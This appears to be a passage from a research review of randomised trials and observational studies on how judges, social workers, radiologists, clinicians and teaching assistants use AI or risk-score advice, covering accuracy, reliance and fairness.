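With the score, wrongful releases fell by 1.1 percentage points. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so wrongful bail orders must have fallen by the same amount. These changes lowered the judge's error rate by 1.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures. But by the same calculation, the error rate was 0.8 points higher for missed hearings and 2.0 points higher for violent crimes.

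None of these differences is statistically significant. With this simple method, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for new crimes and missed hearings, and about five for violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics. They also found no significant change in correct decisions, and no significant evidence that seeing the score helped the judge override it correctly. The trial is evidence against a large improvement, but it could have missed one of a few percentage points.

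The researchers then looked for kinds of cases where showing the score would help. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only for defendants who had fairly high scores for missing court and new crime, and a flag for violence. This would have reduced errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score. If the score helps mainly with the most obviously risky defendants, it is of limited use, because a judge is likely to notice them anyway.

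### Results by race and gender

Seeing the score did not significantly change how accurate the judge's decisions were for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women. The judge's agreement with the score rose most clearly for white defendants and for men. The counts in the first analysis also show how often the judge released defendants in each group.

| Defendants | Released without the score | Released with the score |
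|---|---|---|
| White men | 75.9% of 381 | 73.4% of 376 |
| Non-white men | 71.3% of 366 | 70.1% of 368 |
| White women | 79.1% of 115 | 79.4% of 131 |
| Non-white women | 79.0% of 81 | 91.8% of 73 |

The judge released women more often than men, by 5.5 percentage points without the score and 12 points with it. Imai and colleagues are right to call the evidence on gender no more than suggestive, because the change in the gap has a margin of error of about nine points. Nearly all the increase in women's release rate came from the 154 non-white women. With the score, the gap between white and non-white defendants narrowed from 3.9 points to 1.3, which could also easily be chance.

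A wider gender gap would not necessarily be unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools can overestimate women's risk of reoffending when they treat women like men. If the judge corrected for this by releasing more women, the decisions could become more accurate. The trial had too few women to show whether this happened.

### Would the score do better alone?

The trial had no group of cases decided by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they disagree affect how they compare.

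In the group where the judge didn't see the score, the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and the defendant's later behaviour shows whether the judge or the score was right. In the other 89, the judge ordered bail when the score recommended release, so nobody knows which was right. Researchers can calculate the result twice, first assuming that the score was right in all 89 cases and then that the judge was.

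For violent crime, the score alone would have made at least 34 more mistakes than the judge in 943 cases, even under the assumptions most favourable to the score. The first analysis recorded a new violent crime by 36 of all the people released in this group. If all 36 were among the 195, the score would have been right about them and wrong about the other 159. If the score was also right in all 89 unknown cases, the judge made 125 mistakes in these disagreements and the score made 159.

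The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which also accounts for chance, confirms that the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge for violent crime. For missed hearings and new crimes, the limits are too wide to establish whether the score or the judge was more accurate overall. For all three outcomes, the score alone would have produced more unnecessary bail orders than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants, even though the score doesn't use race.

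These comparisons count a wrongful release and a wrongful bail order as equally bad, which many people would dispute. For violent crime, the judge clearly does better than the score only if a wrongful bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed hearings, that ratio must be at least 1.63. Someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as unnecessary bail therefore can't tell from these data whether the judge or the score is preferable.

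The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to decide each case as a Dane County judge. It too would have ordered far more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, but a better model given only these inputs would also lack information about the circumstances of the arrest.

### The Utah trial and the effect of bail

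The same score was harsher than the judge in Dane County but far more lenient than the judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The score recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, while judges who didn't see it released about 18%.

These judges made their decisions without a hearing, after logging into an online system and reading the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they chose to look up. The study randomly selected which defendants' files also contained the PSA, and kept each defendant in the same group after any later arrest. It excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read.

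Judges released about 24% of defendants when they saw the score, roughly five percentage points more than when they did not. With so many cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But judges who saw the score were still much stricter than it advised, ordering bail against a recommendation to release in 46.1% of all cases, compared with 52.7% without the score.

It is harder to tell whether the extra releases were an improvement. Among defendants for whom judges set bail against the recommendation without having seen the score, 14% were rearrested within two years. The other 86% might not all have been safe to release, since some may have avoided rearrest only because they were in jail.

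Imai and colleagues use this problem to argue that risk scores predict the wrong thing. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Bail would reduce this chance to 10% for the first defendant but leave it at 40% for the second. A risk score treats them identically because it predicts only what happens without bail. A judge who wants to prevent crime would have a much stronger reason to order bail for the first.

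The researchers divide defendants into four types:

| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

The Dane County analysis counts bail for a "hopeless" defendant as correct because the person would have offended if released, even though bail did not prevent the offence. It also counts bail for a "backlash" defendant, who offends because of the bail, as no worse than bail for a "safe" one. A "triage score" would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type, and a court could then rate how bad each decision would be for each type.

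In Utah, whether it is better to show judges the score depends on how much weight each harm is given. Judges who saw the score ordered less bail, so the case for showing it is stronger the more harmful bail itself is considered. Giving weight to the harm of jailing people who would have behaved well also tends to favour the score at first, but the advantage weakens as that weight grows, because the researchers' formula also gives more weight to the harm of releasing people whose crimes bail would have prevented. For some combinations of weights, the data don't show which option is better.

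Estimating the effect of bail requires a stronger assumption than comparing judges with and without the score. Nobody can observe the same defendant both released and on bail, so the researchers compared similar defendants who received different decisions. This works only if they know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Utah suits this method unusually well because judges decided without a hearing and the researchers obtained the files the judges read, including the officers' accounts, which they analysed with a language model. The assumption could still fail if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

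*Triage Score* shows that ranking defendants by baseline risk can lead to different decisions from ranking them by what bail would achieve. A court that adopted the second approach would have to state openly how much unnecessary jailing it would accept to prevent one crime. The paper does not build a score that a court could use.

### Simulated gains and real overrides

The trials' results look small beside the large cuts in crime or jailing that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated in 2018. Their study is one of several that use differences between judges to deal with selective labels. If courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can take the people a lenient judge released, have the model choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the crimes of those still free with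 the crimes of those the stricter judge released. They know how the people in the first group behaved because the lenient judge released them.

A simulation of this kind applies every recommendation. In Dane County, showing the judge the score raised agreement with its recommendations by only 5.6 percentage points. If the score changed only that share of decisions, it could have lowered the error rate by at most 5.6 points. Even a better score could not produce the simulated gains if the judge's decisions changed so little in response.

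Kleinberg and colleagues also used a more complex model than the PSA. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. This may explain part of the difference, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that such models predict crime better than older methods. They suggest that complex models gain little when the inputs are a few facts such as age and criminal history. They could identify only one such model in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

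If judges override most of the advice they disagree with, the results depend heavily on whether they choose the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to overreact less than their colleagues to striking events.

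This appears to contradict the Dane County study, where the judge did better than the score for violent crime, but the two studies count different mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the other study measures misconduct by released defendants, whereas theirs also counts unnecessary bail, which is the mistake the PSA would have made most often. The algorithms and courts also differed. Only one judge took part in the Dane County study, and that judge may have been better than most.

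Pressure on judges to follow an algorithm may not reduce misconduct before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed when judges followed the algorithm more often, and their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

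### Judges who see only some of the scores

In both trials, the same judges decided some cases with the score and others without it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this can change how judges respond to the score. A court that adopts a score will normally show it in every case. A judge who sees it only half the time may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently, or may learn its patterns and apply them to cases without a score. The trial's estimate of the effect of full use would then be wrong.

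Raji and Liu describe three ways in which this could happen. The first, exposure, is that judges may pay more attention to scores the more often they see them. Suppose a judge disagrees with the recommendation in 30% of cases. She follows it anyway in 40% of those cases when half her cases have a score, as in the trial, and in 60% when all of them do. The score would then change 12% of decisions in the trial's scored cases, but 18% under full use.

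The second is limited capacity. A judge may be unwilling or unable to respond to more than a certain number of high-risk warnings. If full use doubled the number of warnings, the same judge might follow the score in only 40% of disagreements, down from 50% in the trial. The score would then change 12% of decisions rather than 15%, so in this case the trial would overestimate the effect.

The third is loss of trust. Judges who see errors in the score may stop following it, and they will see more errors if the score is less accurate or is shown more often. This seems more relevant to hospitals than to bail courts. A doctor may learn within hours that an alarm was false, while a judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant offended, and never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

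Imai and colleagues tested whether scores in earlier cases affected later decisions in Dane County, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test couldn't detect the problem they describe. The test checks whether the order of cases matters, but the judge saw the score in about half of cases throughout, so a steady reluctance to use the score would look the same in any order.

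Raji and Liu also ran simulations with the Dane County data, dividing the cases among two or three imaginary judges. Varying how often each judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but changed it little for white men. The simulations show how large the error could be if judges behave as Raji and Liu suppose, but they aren't evidence that judges do. Non-white women, for whom the estimate changed most, were also the smallest group.

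The remedy is to randomise by judge as well as by case. Some judges would see the score in every case and others in none, and a larger trial could add judges who see it in half their cases. If the score affected judges who always saw it more than those who saw it half the time, this would support Raji and Liu's first mechanism, and researchers could estimate the size of the error in earlier trials.

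A trial that assigns risk scores to judges at random needs many judges. With only two, any difference might come from one being stricter than the other, even with thousands of cases. Dane County, with a single judge, could not have run such a trial. Statewide reforms in Virginia and Kentucky reached many more judges, but neither state assigned the scores to judges at random. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that in Kentucky, lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

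## Randomised trials in child protection, clinics and classrooms

Randomised trials outside the courts have involved far more professionals than the Dane County trial, which had a single judge, and some have measured outcomes that don't depend on the professional's own decision. In child protection, health care and university teaching, staff generally did better work with an AI whose advice they could reject, judging by whom they investigated, what they wrote in their notes or how well their students revised. There is less evidence that the people they served ended up better off, and the most direct evidence of this comes from child protection.

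### The Colorado child protection trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect. Each team decides whether to send an investigator to the family, and does so in about 30% of cases. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

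For 17 months from November 2020, teams could consult a risk score for a randomly selected half of households. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, so the comparison group should have gone without a score throughout.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at 20. A fairly simple statistical model calculates it, mostly from the household's earlier contact with the agency. The model doesn't use race, ethnicity or the new allegation, which only the team knows about. Its AUC is 0.76, somewhat higher than those of the pretrial tools used in courts.

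Workers could already look up nearly everything the score summarised, and they were free not to consult the score. They recorded it in 73% of the cases where it was available, which probably understates how often they looked at it. Their training stressed that the score could not settle a case. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history, and does not allow one when the allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, however high the score.

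### Hospital records as an independent outcome

The agency's own records would have been a poor measure of whether children were safer. An agency can confirm abuse only in families it investigates, and its staff decide who goes into foster care. A change in confirmed abuse or foster care placements could therefore reflect a change in the staff's behaviour rather than in the children's lives. This is the selective labels problem again, and the remedy is to use an outcome that someone else records for everyone, whatever the professional decided.

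Grimon and Mills used records from hospitals across the state to count six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care at home might have prevented. They left out the first 30 days after each report because an investigator may send a child with an untreated condition to a doctor, which would make a helpful investigation look harmful.

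Injury admissions were 21% lower when teams had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect) was 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. An index combining all six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. This is a small change for the average child, but children the agency placed in foster care scored only 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

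The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them into an index. Other ways of combining them give similar results, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.1. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but this was not a planned test. The total number of hospital visits barely changed, so families probably weren't just avoiding hospitals.

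About a third of the randomised children are missing from the analysis, partly because of a programming error in the randomisation, but the remaining children were well matched across groups. The trial provides fairly good evidence that the score protected some children, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### How the score may have helped

Teams that had the score did not investigate more families, or high-scoring children more often. If the score helped, it must have changed which children they chose for reasons other than a high score.

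Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available. Because the two groups started with the same average risk, this suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe to leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was not.

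Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

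This explanation is plausible, but the changes in wording are small, and a score based on family history might prompt people to write "prior" without improving their thinking. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's past.

The risk score was useful but did not lead to more investigations of high-risk children, possibly because children at high risk do not always benefit from a visit. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year, and another visit might have achieved little. The distinction between risk and benefit also matters in bail decisions.

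### Would the score have done better alone?

The law did not allow a group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They ranked the children in the comparison group by score and supposed that the agency would investigate the top 30%. Where the workers had made the same choice, the outcome was known. Where the workers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the score. For children in the top 30% whom the workers had not investigated, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

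Teams with the score did better than this simulated rule across the range the researchers consider realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence on harm therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that people with the algorithm would outperform automation. There is firmer evidence that the rule would have changed who was investigated. It would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

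The score was also poorly suited to making decisions alone because it ignored the allegation. A current language model that read the caller's account might do much better.

Nobody knows the right decision for each family, so the trial could not count cases of overreliance or underreliance, but it did provide one indirect check. When teams had no access to the score, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 when teams had access. Requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 might therefore have prevented considerable harm before they had the tool, but would probably have prevented little more once they had it.

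### Black children and statistical power

Before the trial, a major worry was that such scores would direct even more investigations at Black families. Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points in the paper's regression results, though its main text gives 60. Access to the score removed nearly all of this gap.

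That would be an important result if confirmed, but only 170 of the children, about 4%, were Black. Dividing them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. Siblings receive the same decision, so one family with three children could shift the investigation rate in such a group by 13 points. The planned analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them at the median, found no significant change. Across all Black children, the gap narrowed by 13 points, but that change was not significant either.

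Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. For the change in the overall gap, the standard error was 10.9 percentage points:

2.8 × 10.9 ≈ 31 points.

The entire gap was only 20 points, so even if the score had eliminated it, the trial would have had less than an even chance of producing a significant result. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a 10-point narrowing would take roughly 1,600 Black children, about nine times as many. With the same share of Black children, the whole trial would need about 44,000 children.

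Low power is also a reason to doubt the significant result for low-scoring Black children. In a small group, only a very large estimate can reach significance, so a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

The trial also estimated gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families. All four shrank by more than half, but none of the changes was statistically significant, and for Black children the p-value was 0.546. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how they had used their statistical software. The estimates are precise enough to make a wider gap unlikely for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children, but not for Black children.

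### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden used another outcome that researchers could observe whatever the professionals decided. Its main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer diagnosed between one screening and the next (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists missed some of these cancers and others grew after the scan, but both kinds are diagnosed later even though the radiologist saw nothing suspicious.

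The researchers randomised women rather than radiologists. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also gave the radiologists decision support. Radiologists could therefore disagree with the AI about what a scan showed, but its score determined whether a colleague checked their reading.

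HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. This result is valuable because radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

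Radiologists with AI also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers, including interval cancers, gives the sensitivity:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

Sensitivity was 73.8% without AI. Most of the increase with AI comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the fall in interval cancers, so sensitivity would have risen even if many of the extra cancers had been harmless ones that needed no treatment. The position paper's argument against this interpretation is that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are still the safer measure, since finding harmless tumours does not reduce their number.

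Screening also has to avoid false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez describes an earlier safety check on the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% had false alarms both with and without AI.

The main results compare two ways of organising screening, so they can't show how often radiologists followed the AI's mistakes. A radiologist reading alone may look less carefully at a scan with a low score. Interval cancers did not rise, so if that happened, the benefits of the new arrangement seem to have offset it. This is reassuring after the planted-error experiments, in which the AI was wrong far more often than in the trial.

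Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports higher sensitivity with AI at every age and level of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it.

### Two trials in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's internship. Its software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the officer types, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

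*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI software. Because each clinician either always or never had access, the study avoided much of the problem that Raji and Liu raise about judges who see a score in only some cases.

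Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and co-wrote the paper. It also selected the physicians who rated the notes, but they did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far this could have influenced the result. A more serious problem is that the tool could affect the ratings without improving care. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts clinicians to fill in what is missing, and the physicians judged care from the same notes, so more complete notes could have raised the ratings by themselves. Errors in recording the patient's history fell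 the most, by 32%, as would be expected if some of the improvement was in the paperwork.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet few patients reported feeling no better. Most primary care patients recover from a minor illness even if the treatment is wrong, so a modest reduction in errors could hardly have a large effect on recovery within a week.

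In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group made follow-up calls, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure.

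The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the software, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate reversed, to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. This is probably because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The adjusted result is not significant and is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that only advises.

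The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises the quality of the officers' decisions. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. But the AI group was no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition.

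Fourteen days may be too short to reveal some benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the software led her to listen to an infant's heart, where she heard a sign of a congenital defect that a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If missed, such a defect might not have caused noticeable problems within two weeks.

The trial may also have understated the benefit because it began only four days after the first study ended. Clinicians in the first study gradually learned to avoid mistakes that set off red alerts, and some of them may have been in the trial's control group.

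### Ignored alerts and green ticks

The Kenyan trials provide unusually good evidence on reliance because the software comments on what the clinician has already written, so researchers can see the clinician's first decision, the AI's response and what the clinician did next.

In the second trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Because the advice was usually sound, most of those unjustified responses must have been failures to follow sound advice fully. Only 42 alerts gave somewhat or clearly unsafe advice, too few for a precise estimate of how often officers accept bad advice.

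Like its red alerts, the software's green signals could mislead, because a clinician who takes green as approval could stop looking for mistakes. In the first study, physicians found a significant treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's last signal on treatment was green. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the true figure is uncertain.

The software also ran in the first study's comparison group, but its output was hidden from clinicians. Researchers could therefore measure this effect by looking at treatment plans that received a green signal on the first check, and comparing how often clinicians corrected the remaining errors when they could see the signal and when they couldn't.

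### AI-assisted feedback on student essays

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American university. Eleven teaching assistants commented on drafts of two essays, which the students then revised. For the first essay, half the students received feedback written with help from FeedbackWriter, an AI system, and half received feedback written without it. The groups swapped for the second essay.

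FeedbackWriter checks a draft against each item in the course's marking guide. It highlights the relevant sentences, shows whether the student has met the requirement and suggests a comment, often as a question. The teaching assistant can adopt, edit or discard each suggestion. The designers left the final comment and score boxes empty so that an assistant could not send the AI's feedback to a student without taking some action. This reverses the usual design, in which accepting a suggestion takes less effort than changing it.

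Students' revisions were half a standard deviation better when assistants had used the AI, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. However, students' scores on a test they took after submitting their revisions did not differ significantly.

The two results are compatible. FeedbackWriter's comments point students towards what the marking guide requires, so students can improve an essay by addressing the comments without understanding the economics much better. The test was a more independent measure of learning because students could not answer it by following comments on a draft. A larger trial, or a test closer to the essay's subject, might still find some effect on learning.

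Revisions improved more when assistants adopted more of the AI's suggestions. This doesn't prove that assistants should accept more of them, because drafts with obvious gaps may have both received more usable suggestions and been easier to improve. Assistants said the suggestions were generally accurate and that mistakes were easy to correct. But as the Greek grading experiment showed, what staff say about an AI is weak evidence of how they use it. The trial's main results do not show how many wrong suggestions reached students, or whether some groups benefited more.

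### What might explain the successes

The trials differ in what they randomised and in how much they can reveal about reliance and unequal effects.

| Trial | Randomised | Could staff ignore the AI? | Evidence on reliance | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Households | Yes | Later harm to high-scoring children whom teams did not investigate | Race, ethnicity, gender, income |
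| Breast screening | Women | Yes when reading a scan, but not in deciding how many radiologists read it | None in the main results | Age, breast density |
| Penda, first study | Clinicians | Yes, after acknowledging red alerts | Share of visits with unresolved red alerts | Seriousness of the case |
| Penda, second trial | Clinical officers | Yes, after acknowledging red alerts | Expert review of 1,000 red alerts | Age, sex |
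| Essay feedback | Students | Yes | Share of suggestions adopted | None in the main results |

Grimon and Mills think their score worked partly because the social workers had information it lacked, and knew that they did. A worker who knows that the score doesn't include the allegation has a clear reason to disagree with it. Kenyan clinical officers also had more information than the AI, since they could examine the patient while it had only their notes. The judges in the court trials had more information too, but their decisions did not clearly improve. Extra information may be necessary for people to improve on an AI, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

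Team discussion is a more distinctive feature of the child protection trial. One worker read the score aloud and the team had to agree on a decision, so a member who wanted to follow or dismiss the score might have had to explain why. But a team decided on every family in the trial, with or without the score, so the trial can't show what teamwork added. Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams and found no clear difference in how much the score reduced harm. They found signs that larger teams reduced disparities more, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random.

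In all these trials, professionals were free to ignore the AI, at least in their final judgement, and the Kenyan results show how this can limit its benefit. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who could see red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians from whom the alerts were hidden. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 13% afterwards. The second trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason officers ignored so much good advice.

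But ranking clinic staff by how many red alerts they resolve also gives them a reason to accept a wrong one. If 4% of alerts are unsafe, as in the second trial, the ranking will probably do more good than harm. With a less accurate AI, or for a group of patients it handles badly, the same ranking could turn underreliance into overreliance.

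## Phased rollouts and comparisons over time

Hospitals and courts often can't decide case by case who gets an AI suggestion. A hospital trains a whole ward at once, and a new sentencing law usually applies to every judge from the same day. Researchers then have to compare places, periods, or people on either side of a cutoff. These comparisons need assumptions that a randomised trial doesn't, but they can cover years of ordinary work, long enough to see whether professionals get better at using a tool, lose interest in it, or lose the ability to work without it.

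### Introducing the AI site by site in random order

In a stepped rollout, every site eventually gets the AI, in an order researchers choose at random. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. It suits an organisation that has decided to adopt a tool but can't install it everywhere at once.

The analysis of a phased rollout has to account for other changes over time. Suppose four clinics start without the AI and one more switches it on each month, so that all four have it by the fifth month. Suppose also that the AI has no effect, but a training programme steadily lowers the diagnostic error rate in every clinic, from 30% in the first month to 22% in the fifth. The average error rate is then 24% with the AI and 28% without it, because most of the months with the AI come late. The AI seems to prevent four errors in every 100 visits. Comparing clinics that have the AI with clinics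 that don't in the same month correctly shows no effect.

Randomizing the order in which sites get the AI makes early and late sites comparable on average, but with only four sites, the best-run clinic could easily get it first by chance. The design also fails if sites start earlier or later than planned for reasons connected to their results, or if staff at a waiting site change how they work because they know the AI is coming. And if clinicians take three months to learn the tool, an average over all the months with the AI will understate its eventual effect.

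Sánchez includes a stepped-wedge trial in four stroke centres. Software alerted the stroke team when a scan seemed to show a blocked large artery in the brain, and treatment began about 11 minutes sooner. Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin used a similar design to test a language model that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomised 66 practitioners, not whole sites, to three staggered starting dates over 24 weeks, and the practitioners reported less exhaustion once they had the software. The main outcomes measured the practitioners' wellbeing, so the trial is weak evidence about whether errors in the drafts affected patients' care.

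### Comparing early and late adopters

Usually nobody draws lots. Some courts adopt a risk score this year and others wait. Suppose detention falls from 40% to 34% of defendants in the adopting courts, and from 41% to 38% in the courts still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(34 − 40) − (38 − 41) = −6 − (−3) = −3 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison of the adopting courts alone would have attributed the whole six-point change to the score. Comparison with the waiting courts suggests that three of those points would have occurred without it.

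This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that detention would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the score. If the adopting courts' detention rate was already falling by one point a year more than the other courts' before anyone used the score, that assumption is doubtful and the true effect is probably closer to −2. Researchers can check earlier years for such differences, but similar trends in the past don't guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar. For example, a new chief judge who introduces a risk score may well introduce other reforms the same month.

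Comparisons can also mislead once the waiting courts adopt the score. Suppose the score lowers detention by three percentage points in a court's first year and by five in its second. If researchers use the early courts as the comparison for the late ones, they subtract the early courts' further two-point fall from the late courts' three-point fall and find an effect of only one point.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

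Many risk tools turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff falls between 13 and 14, a defendant who scores 13 and one who scores 14 may be almost identical, yet only one gets a recommendation for release. If judges treat the two very differently, the recommendation is the likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Comparing people just above and below the cutoff assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there. The assumption fails if the person filling in the form adjusts the points to get the result they want, or if the same cutoff triggers something besides the recommendation. Even when the assumption holds, the result applies only to defendants near the cutoff, not to the safest or most dangerous ones, for whom supporters of risk scores expect the largest gains.

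### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the state's sentencing commission designed a risk score to choose which ones. Courts statewide began using the score in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous spells in adult jail or prison. If the total is low enough, the officer or prosecutor ticks a box on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment, which the judge can ignore.

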